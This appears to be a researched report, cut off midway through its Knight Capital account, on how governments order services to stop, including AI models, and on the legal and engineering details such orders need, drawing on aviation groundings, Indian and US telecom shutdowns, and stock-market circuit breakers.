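# Government orders to halt AI services: legal powers and the engineering they require

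## What an order to stop a service must specify

A halt order is a binding government instruction to stop, restrict or withdraw a service, model or product. Governments use such orders to ground aircraft, cut telephone networks, suspend trading and pull medicines from pharmacies. The practice extended to AI services in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. As a result, the company had to disable both models for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

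Politicians and journalists often call such a power a "kill switch". *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that this phrase obscures most of what must be decided, including who may use the switch, on what evidence, and what happens afterwards. Even a simple switch can fail for reasons unrelated to engineering. In February 2026, a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and he died ten days later. Riders had passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button.

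### The parts of a halt order

A complete halt order specifies nine things. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) order that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019 covers nearly all of them in two printed pages. The table lists them with the corresponding terms from that order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019).

| Part | Question | Answer in the 737 MAX order |
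|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Who may order the halt, and under what law? | The FAA's acting head, under a statute on emergency orders |
| Trigger | What must the issuer find first? | An emergency in air safety that requires immediate action |
| Addressee | Whom does the order bind? | Anyone flying the aircraft in US territory, and US-certificated operators everywhere |
| Scope | What does the order cover? | Two models, with permits available for storage, test and repair flights without passengers |
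| Deadline | When must the activity stop? | At once, though aircraft in the air may complete their soonest planned landing |
| Proof of compliance | How does the issuer know that it stopped? | No reporting duty; penalties for each forbidden flight |
| Duration | How long does the order last? | Until the FAA rescinds or modifies it |
| Review | Who can overturn it? | A federal appeals court, on a petition filed within 60 days |
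| Conditions for lifting | What must change first? | An FAA finding that the emergency no longer requires the ban |

The trigger for an order determines how early an agency can act. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX on March 13, two of the aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 189 and 157 people, and investigators had not established the cause of either crash. The FAA had new information from the second wreck and better satellite tracking data, which together showed "some similarities" between the two flights. The statute required only a finding of emergency. If it had required proof of a defect, the fleet would have kept flying until the investigators finished. Even so, the FAA acted two days after China and one day after the European regulator.

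The choice of issuer also affects how quickly a service can be stopped. Perez compares several safety laws. An American workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant; the Secretary of Labor has to petition a federal court. Under the Clean Air Act, if a lawsuit would be impracticable, the environmental regulator can issue its own order lasting up to sixty days. The European Union's Seveso Directive, which governs major industrial hazards, goes further by requiring governments to prohibit the operation of a site with seriously deficient safety measures.

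An order is most open to legal challenge over its scope. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A district court blocked the suspension as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court held that the injunction applied only to the order it named. The FAA's order grounding two aircraft models better addressed the objection about scope because it stated that the models shared nearly identical design features, so evidence about one aircraft applied to all of them.

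The FAA did not need to say much about proof of compliance, because an airliner in flight is hard to hide. The agency could count each flight as a violation, with a penalty of up to $13,333 each for an individual or a small business, and an airline also risked losing its certificate. A regulator that halts software cannot observe the activity in this way, so its order must specify what evidence the addressee has to hand over.

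The FAA's grounding of the 737 MAX had no end date. It ended in November 2020, when the agency was ready to specify the repair. The *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2022) required corrective action on existing aircraft "before further flight", along with pilot training and maintenance. For AI, Perez would instead have an emergency order state its reasons and expire after a short period unless the agency renewed it on fresh evidence. The order would also name the conditions for resuming service and the person who may certify that the addressee has met them. An open-ended order suits a known fault with a testable repair, while an expiry date matters more when the agency acted on little evidence and might never review its decision. However, an expiry date alone could put an unrepaired system back into service because an official missed a deadline.

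### Four meanings of "stop"

"Stop the service" is ambiguous, and an addressee can comply with one reading of it while the activity that worried the regulator goes on. The phrase can mean any of four things:

- The service takes no new customers, while existing ones carry on as before.
- The service accepts no new requests from anyone.
- Work already running comes to an end.
- The addressee undoes the effects of past work.

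The orders against Paytm Payments Bank show how widely the scope of a stop can vary. The bank held the accounts and wallets behind Paytm, an app people in India use to pay shops, bills and each other. In March 2022 the country's central bank told it to stop signing up new customers at once and to hire an outside firm to audit its computer systems. Under the Reserve Bank of India's *Action against Paytm Payments Bank Ltd under section 35 A*, sign-ups could resume only with specific permission, after the regulator had reviewed the audit. This was a narrow stop, because existing customers could still make payments through the app.

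The audit supplied the grounds for a wider order. In a second *Action against Paytm Payments Bank Ltd under Section 35A* (2024), dated January 31, the Reserve Bank of India cited "persistent non-compliances" and barred further deposits, credits and top-ups. Customers could still use their available balances. The Reserve Bank set a later deadline for transactions already under way. Paytm Payments Bank had until March 15 to settle every transaction begun by February 29, and could process nothing after that.

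On February 16 the Reserve Bank of India extended even this timetable, on the ground that customers and merchants might need a little more time to make other arrangements. A week later it announced additional steps, because the bank subject to the directions could take no further credits into accounts and wallets after March 15. It therefore took almost two years and several sets of directions to get from the first meaning of "stop" to the third. None of the directions reversed payments that had already gone through, which would have been the fourth meaning.

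### Immediate and controlled stops

If an order applies to work already running, someone has to decide how that work should end. An immediate stop cuts off the system's ability to act at once, while a controlled stop brings the work to a safe state before doing so.

The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 60204-1, *Safety of machinery* (2016), defines three stop categories for factory machinery. The motor manufacturer JVL reproduces the wording in a product manual, and Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* gives matching definitions. In these definitions, an "actuator" is a motor or other part that moves the machine.

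- **Category 0** is an immediate removal of power to the actuators. The standard calls this an uncontrolled stop.
- **Category 1** is a controlled stop. The actuators keep their power until the machine has come to rest, and then lose it.
- **Category 2** is a controlled stop after which the actuators keep their power.

According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a robot arm in a category 0 stop can swing off its programmed path because each joint brakes as fast as it can. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path and loses power once it has stopped. For an emergency stop, the standard allows only category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment, and the emergency stop must override every other function, as JVL notes. The standard excludes category 2, which leaves the machine with the power to move again.

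An immediate stop can cause the harm it was meant to prevent. A chemical reactor holds material under heat and pressure, and cutting the power at the wrong moment may release it. American workplace-safety law therefore lets a plant under a court order shut down "in a safe and orderly manner". The FAA made a similar allowance for aircraft in flight, and the Reserve Bank of India made one for payments already in progress.

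A controlled stop takes time and depends on the equipment that is in doubt. Universal Robots uses a category 0 stop when a fault occurs in the safety-related parts of the control system. This makes sense because a faulty controller may not be able to bring the arm safely to rest. The same reasoning applies to any automated system whose behaviour prompted the order.

A stopped system can also start again if keeping it stopped depends on something else staying on. In July 2013 a crew parked an oil train on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. They set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it relied partly on air brakes fed by a running locomotive. Firefighters who came to put out a fire in the locomotive shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and forty-seven people died. Perez points out that regulators responded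 with rules on securing a train after it has stopped, and that AI laws hardly address how to keep a stopped system from restarting.

In software, an immediate stop might mean killing a program or cancelling its access to an account. This is quick, but it can leave an unfinished action in an unknown state. For example, a customer may have paid while the shop has no order. In a controlled stop, the program would refuse new tasks, finish or reverse the current step, and record where things stand before its access is cut. The software equivalent of category 2 is a pause, in which the program stays loaded and keeps its access.

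### Weights, hosted models and agents

Where an AI model runs and what it has access to determine what an order can reach in the service. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes as the billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. Training sets those numbers. Inference is the process of running the trained model to produce an output, and it happens each time a user sends a request.

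Most people use hosted models, which run on machines owned by the provider or a cloud company. The user's text travels over the internet to those machines, where software checks the account and passes the text to a server that holds the weights. The server computes an answer piece by piece and sends it back, while the weights stay on those machines. A provider can therefore close sign-ups, refuse requests or stop an answer halfway, but it cannot take back answers that users already have. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutdown "relatively technically straightforward" as long as the AI systems are contained in data centres.

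Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, with no connection to the company that trained it. An order to that company can stop downloads from its own site, but existing copies will keep working. To stop those, a government would have to find each person running a copy and legally require them to shut it down.

Even for a hosted model, an order to halt "the model" needs to specify exactly what it prohibits. Rozenshtein distinguishes control over the weights, over particular dangerous outputs, and over any access to the running model. A ban on exporting the weights would not affect ordinary users of a hosted model, who never receive them, while a ban on access would cut off all users, including those with harmless requests.

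AI agents complicate matters further. A chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment service. The model still produces only text. If a user asks it to send an email, it writes a request, and a separate program with access to the mail account sends the email. Perez concludes that ordinary measures will stop this program, whatever the model produces, because it is conventional software. But switching off the model does not by itself switch off the program, which may still hold credentials and queued jobs.

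The four meanings of "stop" have different effects in one of Perez's scenarios, in which an agent managing an investment account sells holdings faster than the owner can read the confirmations. Barring new customers does not help this owner. Refusing new requests to the model may leave sale orders waiting at the broker. Cancelling those orders ends the running work, but the completed sales stand, and unwinding them is slow, costly and incomplete. The order must also specify who has to act, since the model, the program and the brokerage account may belong to three different companies.

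### Comparing one halting power with another

Four questions help compare halting powers in fields as different as medicine and telecommunications. How long does it take the government to issue the order and the addressee to carry it out? How broad is the order, and how many people who had no part in the problem lose a service? How does anyone check that the activity has stopped? What must the addressee already have built for the order to work?

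A statute can authorize an order that no company is equipped to carry out, a problem that is easy to overlook. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) set out an early framework for correcting AI models already in use. It puts preparation before monitoring, execution and recovery, and includes emergency shutdown among the possible corrections. A company cannot restrict a service by country unless it records where its users are, or wind down running tasks unless it keeps a list of them.

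Some evidence suggests that the legal power to stop an AI system is missing more often than the technical means. Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, nothing stopped the system. A stop was possible but absent in 632 cases, and 506 of these lacked legal authority. That proportion depends heavily on the choice to classify deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, even though reliable screening for them is not technically feasible. For agents and for systems that cause physical harm, the technical means to stop them was usually missing instead.

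## Suspending telephone and internet service: India and the United States

Governments shut down telephone and internet services hundreds of times a year. India accounts for many of these shutdowns and has published detailed rules for them. The United States has a broad wartime statute that presidents have seldom used and a largely secret procedure for cutting mobile service.

### India's suspension rules

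On November 22, 2024, India's Ministry of Communications published the *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024*, which replaced rules from 2017. The grounds for a suspension come from the Telecommunications Act, 2023, which allows one in a public emergency or in the interest of public safety.

Normally, only the Union Home Secretary can issue the order for the central government, and only the secretary in charge of the home department can issue it for a state. Both are civil servants. If "unavoidable circumstances" prevent them from acting, they can authorize another officer who ranks at least as high as a joint secretary to the central government.

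Every order must give its reasons, and the government must publish it. It must name a clearly defined area, the type of service to suspend and a duration. The official must also have considered that no other reasonable means would achieve the purpose. Four time limits then apply:

- An emergency order lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours.
- A copy of every order must reach a review committee within 24 hours.
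- The committee must meet within five days and record whether the order complies with the Act.
- No order may last longer than fifteen days.

The three-member review committee can set an order aside. In a state, its members are the chief secretary, the law secretary and one other secretary, who cannot be the home secretary. This keeps the official who signed the order off the committee, but all three members work for the government that issued it.

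The rules also require each operator to appoint a "nodal officer" in advance for every service area, state or union territory to receive orders and carry them out. A police officer of at least superintendent rank delivers the order, in writing or by secure electronic message. The rules set no deadline for the operator to comply, and they do not require a report that service has stopped or resumed.

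Two of the time limits are weaker than they look. The fifteen-day ceiling applies to each order, and the rules don't prevent a government from issuing another when the first expires. The five-day limit for review is longer than most shutdowns. Worldwide, 70.8 percent of the incidents in the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) lasted a day or less. The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* tracker lists a two-day shutdown in the Indian town of Chomu, which ended before a committee would have had to meet. Another, across the district of Malkangiri, lasted six days and 18 hours.

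### Anuradha Bhasin and the duty to publish

In a case about Jammu and Kashmir, India's Supreme Court had already required governments to publish their orders. The central government revoked the region's autonomous status in August 2019 and shut down the internet there. The journalist Anuradha Bhasin and the politician Ghulam Nabi Azad challenged the restrictions, and the court gave its judgment in *Anuradha Bhasin versus Union of India and Ors* (Ramana, 2020) on January 10, 2020.

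The court held that the constitution protects freedom of expression online, but it did not forbid shutdowns. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's case summary, *Anuradha Bhasin v Union of India & Ors* (2020), a government could impose even a complete shutdown if it was not permanent and met tests of necessity and proportionality. A restriction is proportionate if it has a legitimate aim, is suitable and necessary for that aim, and is the least restrictive way to achieve it. Governments also had to publish their orders, so that people could challenge them in court, and a review committee had to re-examine each suspension periodically, according to The Legal Quorum's *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India, (2020) 3 SCC 637*.

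The ruling did not end the shutdown, which lasted more than 550 days in all, the longest that the Internet Society has recorded in a democracy. Four months after the judgment, petitioners returned to the Supreme Court of India (2020) to seek faster 4G mobile service for the region. They alleged that the authorities had issued blanket orders and never set up a review committee. There is little evidence on how often such committees meet or whether they ever overturn an order.

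*Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) reported that India had 428 recorded shutdowns between 2020 and 2024, and that most of the state governments responsible still did not publish their orders. It proposed a central database of shutdown orders and review decisions. Its count predates the 2024 rules, which repeat the duty to publish but do little to enforce it. Under those rules, an emergency order lapses if the home secretary does not confirm it, but failure to publish an order does not automatically end it.

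Shutdowns during school and university exams also raise doubts about necessity. The Internet Society lists India, Algeria, Iraq and Syria as the most notable countries for this practice. The aim is to prevent cheating, but students can still cheat using an ordinary phone call and a hidden earpiece, while everyone else in the area loses internet access. It is hard to see how such an order could be the least restrictive option.

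### The American president's war powers

American law gives the president much broader discretion. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) treats radio and wire separately.

The president may close any radio station, including those in mobile phone networks, for as long as he sees fit if he "deems it necessary" for national security or defense. He must either first proclaim that there is a war, a threat of war, a disaster, a public danger or some "other national emergency", or be acting to preserve the country's neutrality. His power over wire communication arises only from a war or the threat of one, and expires no later than six months after the war or threat ends. Congress can end that power sooner by a concurrent resolution.

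Apart from the proclamation, section 706 has few of the elements in the Indian rules. It does not require the president to explain why a particular network must close, limit the order to a defined area or send it to a review committee. A company that willfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $5,000, and an individual can go to prison for up to a year. The section entitles owners to compensation if the government takes over their equipment but provides none for a closure.

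The telecommunications lawyer Frederick Joyce criticized these powers in JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), pointing out that the Act leaves "war" and "national emergency" undefined, so a president could call almost anything an emergency. That objection holds, but his claim that no president had ever invoked the section appears to be wrong. The notes in the U.S. Code list an executive order of December 10, 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, on the control of radio stations and the priority of communications. President Truman revoked it in 1947.

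A bill by Representative Anna Eshoo, summarized by her office in *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, would have narrowed the president's power under section 706. The president could have acted only against an imminent and specific threat to human life or national security, using the least restrictive means available, and would have had to notify congressional leaders beforehand or within twelve hours. The 2024 text of section 706 contains none of these requirements.

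### Standard Operating Procedure 303 and the BART shutdown

Section 706 is of little use to local officials who fear a bomb set off by phone. After the London transport bombings of July 2005, New York's transit authority suspended mobile service in two road tunnels. It first said the police had asked for this, then blamed a miscommunication. The police denied asking, CBS News reported, and the Department of Homeland Security said the federal communications agency had made no recommendation.

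A presidential advisory committee then called for a single government process, which led to Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303), approved by the government in March 2006. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the procedure in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2015). A state's homeland security adviser or the federal department's operations center decides to cut service. A federal coordinating center then authenticates the request, asks a fixed series of questions to determine whether the shutdown is necessary, and notifies the mobile operators in the affected area. A similar process restores service.

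The Department of Homeland Security called this a "unified voluntary process". SOP 303 therefore sets out who may ask for a shutdown and how operators can recognize a genuine request, but unlike a halt order, it does not by itself oblige them to comply.

The procedure did not prevent a local agency from acting on its own. In July 2011 a police officer for BART, the San Francisco area's rapid transit railway, shot and killed Charles Hill at a station. A protest eight days later disrupted 96 trains. BART then received information that protesters planned to use phones to coordinate another demonstration on August 11. It decided to cut mobile service from 4 p.m. for up to four hours, and told the mobile operators shortly beforehand. Service returned at 7 p.m.

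BART kept the shutdown small in scope. Phones still worked at street level and at above-ground stations, and the agency sent more than 120 extra police and staff with radios to the four downtown stations and the trains between them. Passengers could use courtesy phones and train intercoms, and BART received no reports of passenger emergencies during the shutdown. Its reason for the shutdown was much harder to defend, because it cut off phone service to every passenger on the platforms to hinder a protest.

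The shutdown showed that the law was unsettled. In their *Emergency Petition for Declaratory Ruling*, the Center for Democracy and Technology and others asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to rule that BART had broken the Communications Act, and that local police cannot order a mobile shutdown without an order from the FCC, a state commission or a court. BART then adopted a policy that limited shutdowns to "extraordinary circumstances", such as a threat to detonate a bomb. The FCC's chairman praised the policy and promised guidance with a "high bar", according to Next TV's *FCC to Provide Guidance on Cell Phone Service Interruptions*. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, wrote that BART's board had "basically admitted" that the new policy would have ruled out the August shutdown.

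The incident also drew attention to SOP 303. In July 2012 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the Department of Homeland Security for its text, including the questions that determine whether a shutdown is necessary. The department first said it could find no such record, but later found the document and released a heavily redacted copy. EPIC sued, and in November 2013 a district court ordered the department to hand over the procedure.

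The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in February 2015. The department had argued that a criminal who learned its verification methods could impersonate an official and interfere with a shutdown, leaving networks available to trigger a bomb. EPIC replied that public records law required the department to identify who would be in danger. The court held that a danger to "any individual" was enough, because nobody can know in advance who will be near a bomb.

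The risk of impersonation is a good reason to hide passwords and contact details, but a weaker reason to hide the criteria for cutting off a city's phones. The department also argued that criminals could exploit knowledge of when it uses shutdowns. The appeals court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether any parts of the document were safe to release, and the department disclosed some new passages in July 2015. The Supreme Court declined to hear EPIC's appeal in January 2016.

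### Why networks stop quickly and why others lose service

A shutdown order can take effect quickly because only a few licensed companies run the mobile networks in any given area. Each controls its cell sites, the masts and antennas that connect phones to the network, from a central operations room. Staff there can switch off mobile data or whole sites across a district without sending anyone out. The Indian nodal officers and the American coordinating center both rely on this arrangement, since each needs to contact only a handful of people.

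Orders are carried out less evenly when they have more recipients. Russia requires each internet provider to block websites independently, and the Internet Society notes that blocking varies between networks as a result. Satellite internet can bypass local operators altogether. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) found that governments and armed groups cut off satellite service 14 times in 2025, up from four the year before. In several countries they did so by confiscating users' terminals, which affected internet access for more than 5,000 people in Syria.

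The same central control makes a shutdown indiscriminate. A cell site serves every phone within range, so cutting mobile data to stop a rumor also keeps shops from taking payments and doctors from consulting records online. If the order also covers voice calls, people may be unable to call an ambulance. The ACLU argued that police who must shut down a whole network to reach one phone are unlikely to have strong enough evidence to justify it.

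Rosson and Anthonio describe several cases of such harm. On the island of Annobón in Equatorial Guinea, a shutdown that began in July 2024 disrupted banking, health care and emergency response. Shutdowns in Russia put children with diabetes at risk. After an earthquake in Myanmar killed more than 2,000 people in March 2025, continuing shutdowns hampered rescue work.

An order could reduce these effects by exempting hospitals, payment systems and emergency numbers, if the operator had already built a way to keep them connected. The Indian rules do not require such exemptions. BART's courtesy phones and extra staff were a reasonable substitute in four stations, but no agency could do the same for a whole district.

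### Detecting a shutdown from outside

If a government does not publish its order, outsiders can still look for the effects in network data, much as they could probe an AI service by sending it requests. The Internet Society relies mainly on four sources. The internet company Cloudflare publishes data on traffic through its network, where a sudden drop from one country is easy to see. The Internet Outage Detection and Analysis (IODA) project checks whether networks in an area can be reached. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) collects tests that volunteers run on their own connections to see which websites and apps work. Regional exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, can also show a loss of traffic.

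These measurements can indicate how providers implemented a ban. Myanmar's military junta blocked Facebook, Instagram and X after its coup in February 2021. OONI and two partner organizations analyzed connection tests, and the results suggested that each company had implemented the ban in its own way. Many tests failed in a way that indicated operators were mostly blocking the services' numerical internet addresses. Some providers had instead tampered with the system that translates website names into those addresses, so that users saw a page announcing the block.

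Traffic data alone can show that a connection failed, but not whether anyone ordered it cut off. When service dropped during protests in Kenya in 2024, internet providers blamed undersea cables, and the government had denied planning any restrictions. The Internet Society considers a deliberate shutdown likely.

Annual totals also depend on what researchers count. Rosson and Anthonio, writing for the digital-rights group Access Now, documented at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. Myanmar had 95 and India had 65, India's lowest figure since 2017. Their total includes blocks on individual platforms, including the 14 hours TikTok was offline in the United States in January 2025 under a federal law. The Internet Society has recorded no shutdowns in North America.

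Small, local shutdowns are the hardest to confirm, and India's are almost exclusively regional. A neighborhood or thinly populated district may contain too few measurement points, and mobile traffic is harder to locate than traffic from fixed lines. The Internet Society considers official acknowledgment especially important evidence in these cases, so an Indian state that withholds its order removes one of the best ways to verify the shutdown. IODA has begun to report on individual networks within a state or province, which helps. Large online platforms could often detect local shutdowns in their own traffic, but they usually publish only national figures, if any.

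## Halting trading and stopping trading algorithms

Securities markets can stop trading far more selectively than an operator can stop a phone network. A regulator can review evidence and suspend one company's stock while thousands of others keep trading. Exchange software automatically halts every stock if prices fall far enough. A brokerage firm can withdraw the orders of a single faulty program, and the law requires firms that trade by computer to be ready to do so.

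### Suspending a stock by order

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can suspend trading in almost any stock under section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 if, in its opinion, the public interest and the protection of investors require it. The SEC can act "summarily", without a hearing first, and a suspension can last up to ten business days, according to Baker McKenzie's *U.S. SEC Halts Trading in 3 Penny Stocks Tied to Cryptocurrency* (2018). In 2018, the SEC suspended trading in three small companies that had announced that they had acquired AAA-rated assets from a subsidiary of a cryptocurrency investor. It did not have to prove first that the announcements were false.

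This time limit is firmer than the fifteen-day limit in India's telecommunications rules, which a government can renew. The SEC once kept a company's stock suspended for more than a year by issuing one ten-day order after another. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that the statute did not allow this, even if the agency reconsidered the case each time.

Section 12(k) also lets the SEC suspend all trading on an exchange for up to 90 days, if it notifies the president and the president does not disapprove. In an emergency, the SEC can change or suspend market rules for ten business days, or up to 30 calendar days if it finds that the emergency continues. It used this emergency power in September 2008 to ban short sales of financial companies' stock. In a short sale, an investor sells borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back more cheaply.

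Trading does not necessarily restart when a suspension ends. For stocks that trade outside the exchanges, the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains that a brokerage firm must meet certain regulatory requirements before anyone can quote prices publicly again. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* reported much longer interruptions after a recent series of suspensions. Requiring a check before trading resumes avoids the weakness of an order that simply expires, but shareholders who did nothing wrong may be unable to sell for months, even though the order lasted two weeks.

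### Circuit breakers

An official cannot weigh evidence during a crash that unfolds in minutes. Exchanges therefore use circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices move too far. US exchanges adopted them for the whole market in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost 22.6 percent in one day the previous October. The exchanges write the rules and the SEC approves them, so they debate whether a halt is justified before a crash happens.

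It took several attempts to find suitable thresholds for halting trading, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms prepared at the SEC's request. The original rules stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points, which was then a 12 percent drop. As the market rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage drop. By October 1997 the threshold was 350 points, and a fall of that size, only 4.54 percent, triggered a half-hour halt. Prices fell further when trading resumed, and a second halt closed the market for the day.

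SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were much too low, and the exchanges replaced them with falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent. The new thresholds were too high to halt trading during the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9 percent and rebounded within minutes.

In 2012 the exchanges settled on the present thresholds, which are falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent from the previous close of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. A fall of 7 or 13 percent before 3:25 p.m. halts trading in all US stocks and stock options for 15 minutes, and each of these halts can occur only once a day. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. According to the SEC, the rules began as a pilot and became permanent in 2022, and the exchanges agreed to review the mechanism whenever the market falls 5 percent.

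Individual stocks have their own limits. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* describes a 2012 "limit up-limit down" rule that prevents trades outside a price band. The band moves with the stock's recent price. If the price stays at one edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

European law likewise requires exchanges to be able to halt trading after a sharp price movement. In exceptional cases they must also be able to cancel or correct completed trades, according to Shearman & Sterling's *European Securities and Markets Authority Publishes Evidence*. Such halts are common enough that *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) uses a sample of 10,000.

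The market-wide circuit breaker, as the Working Group described it, does not start monitoring the S&P 500 until 9:30 a.m., so overnight trading needs separate price bands. Major US exchanges scheduled their first overnight sessions for December 6, 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) planned to trade from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. with price limits of 20 percent, EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026) reported. PolicyRisk's *Exchanges Add Safety Bands for After-Hours Stock Swings* (2026) describes the exchanges' joint plan for temporary overnight bands.

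### The four halts of March 2020

Before March 2020, the market-wide circuit breaker had stopped trading on only one day, in 1997, as Sidley's *2020 Hindsight* notes. It then stopped trading four times in eight trading days as COVID-19 spread. The table gives the timings and price falls that the MWCB Working Group reported. All four halts came at the 7 percent threshold and lasted 15 minutes before reopening began.

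| Date | Halt began | Reopening began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

Each halt spread through a chain of messages. A central data processor had calculated the three threshold values before the market opened, and from 9:30 a.m. it received a new S&P 500 value every second. When the index fell 7 percent, the processor sent a message to all subscribers to its data feed. The exchange that listed each stock then sent a separate halt message for that stock through the same feed. This stopped trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds. The options exchanges then halted about 900,000 types of contract.

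Some trading continued briefly after the halts began. Options exchanges canceled about 5,000 trades reported after the halts began. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which trades futures on the S&P 500, did not subscribe to the stock market's feed. Its staff listened on a conference call for the NYSE to announce each halt and stopped the related futures by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime, and CME let those trades stand.

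The automatic halt also relied on one company's calculation of the index that triggers it. S&P Dow Jones Indices ran the calculation at three data centers, but the Working Group still considered it a single point of failure because no separate organization maintained a backup. The group recommended an independent calculation, which the company said it intended to set up.

The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Soon after trading resumed, second-to-second swings in quoted prices fell to about the level of other turbulent days that spring. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, also studied the four halts using detailed trading data and found that stock returns stabilized on average after trading resumed, according to Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* (2022).

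These findings are encouraging but do not prove that the halts caused the calm. A halt begins at an extreme moment, and some of the panic might have faded in the next 15 minutes anyway. Nobody can observe the same morning without a halt, and both studies came from groups with a stake in the system. The index also went lower after every halt, so the halts are better understood as a way to give buyers and sellers time to respond than as a way to stop prices from falling.

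A threshold may also act as a magnet, as investors rush to sell before trading halts. In 2016 an SEC advisory subcommittee cited some evidence of this from China and suggested raising the first threshold to 10 percent. The Working Group found no sign of it in March 2020. On March 11, for example, the index fell 6.07 percent but did not reach 7. However, three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, one after a single second. That left investors little time to see the threshold approaching and react, so March 2020 was a weak test of the theory.

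### Reopening by auction

When the 15 minutes are up, each stock reopens through an auction on the exchange that lists it. During a halt, most exchanges let investors enter and cancel orders, which wait in a queue. At the end, the listing exchange looks for the single price that matches the most buy and sell orders, and carries out those trades together. If no orders match, it reopens the stock by publishing a quote. Other exchanges wait for the listing exchange to reopen a stock before they trade it.

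Reopening with an auction collects buy and sell orders before any trades take place. If trading resumed order by order, the first few sellers might find hardly any buyers and push the price down sharply. In March 2020, every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On the three mornings with early halts, about as many shares traded in the opening and reopening auctions combined as in normal opening auctions in January.

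How well the auction worked depended on its rules. Two exchanges limited how far the price could move in a reopening auction, and extended the auction if orders implied a price beyond the limit. Exchange-traded products (funds and similar investments that trade like stocks) were less likely to need another pause if they reopened this way. Nasdaq later adopted the same system. CME has also changed its rules so that stock index futures reopen after ten minutes, which gives stock investors five minutes to see where prices are heading before the stock market can reopen.

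Exchanges also use auctions to end planned halts. FindKnowDo's *NYSE Arca Proposes Trading-Halt Rule Change for Corporate Actions* describes a proposal to pause trading in a stock overnight before a major corporate action takes effect. Firms used to prepare their systems while the market was closed, but longer trading hours would leave them only an hour to do so. Trading would resume with an auction at 8 a.m.

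An exchange can end a trading halt with an auction, without an official certifying that anything is safe. This is reasonable after a panic, when the exchange's equipment is working and investors mainly need time to find a price. It would be a poor way to restart a faulty trading program, because the owner has to find and repair the fault first.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

In 2012, the brokerage firm Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed stocks. On August 1, one of its systems bought and sold stocks uncontrollably for about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

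The system, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight was updating it for a new NYSE program that would begin on August 1. The update reused a software flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 the firm moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg afterward.

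The failure then unfolded in five steps:

1. From July 27, Knight installed the update in stages. A technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers, and the firm did not require a second person to check the work.
2. At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, a Knight system began sending staff automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
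3. When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a way to tell when a customer's order was complete.
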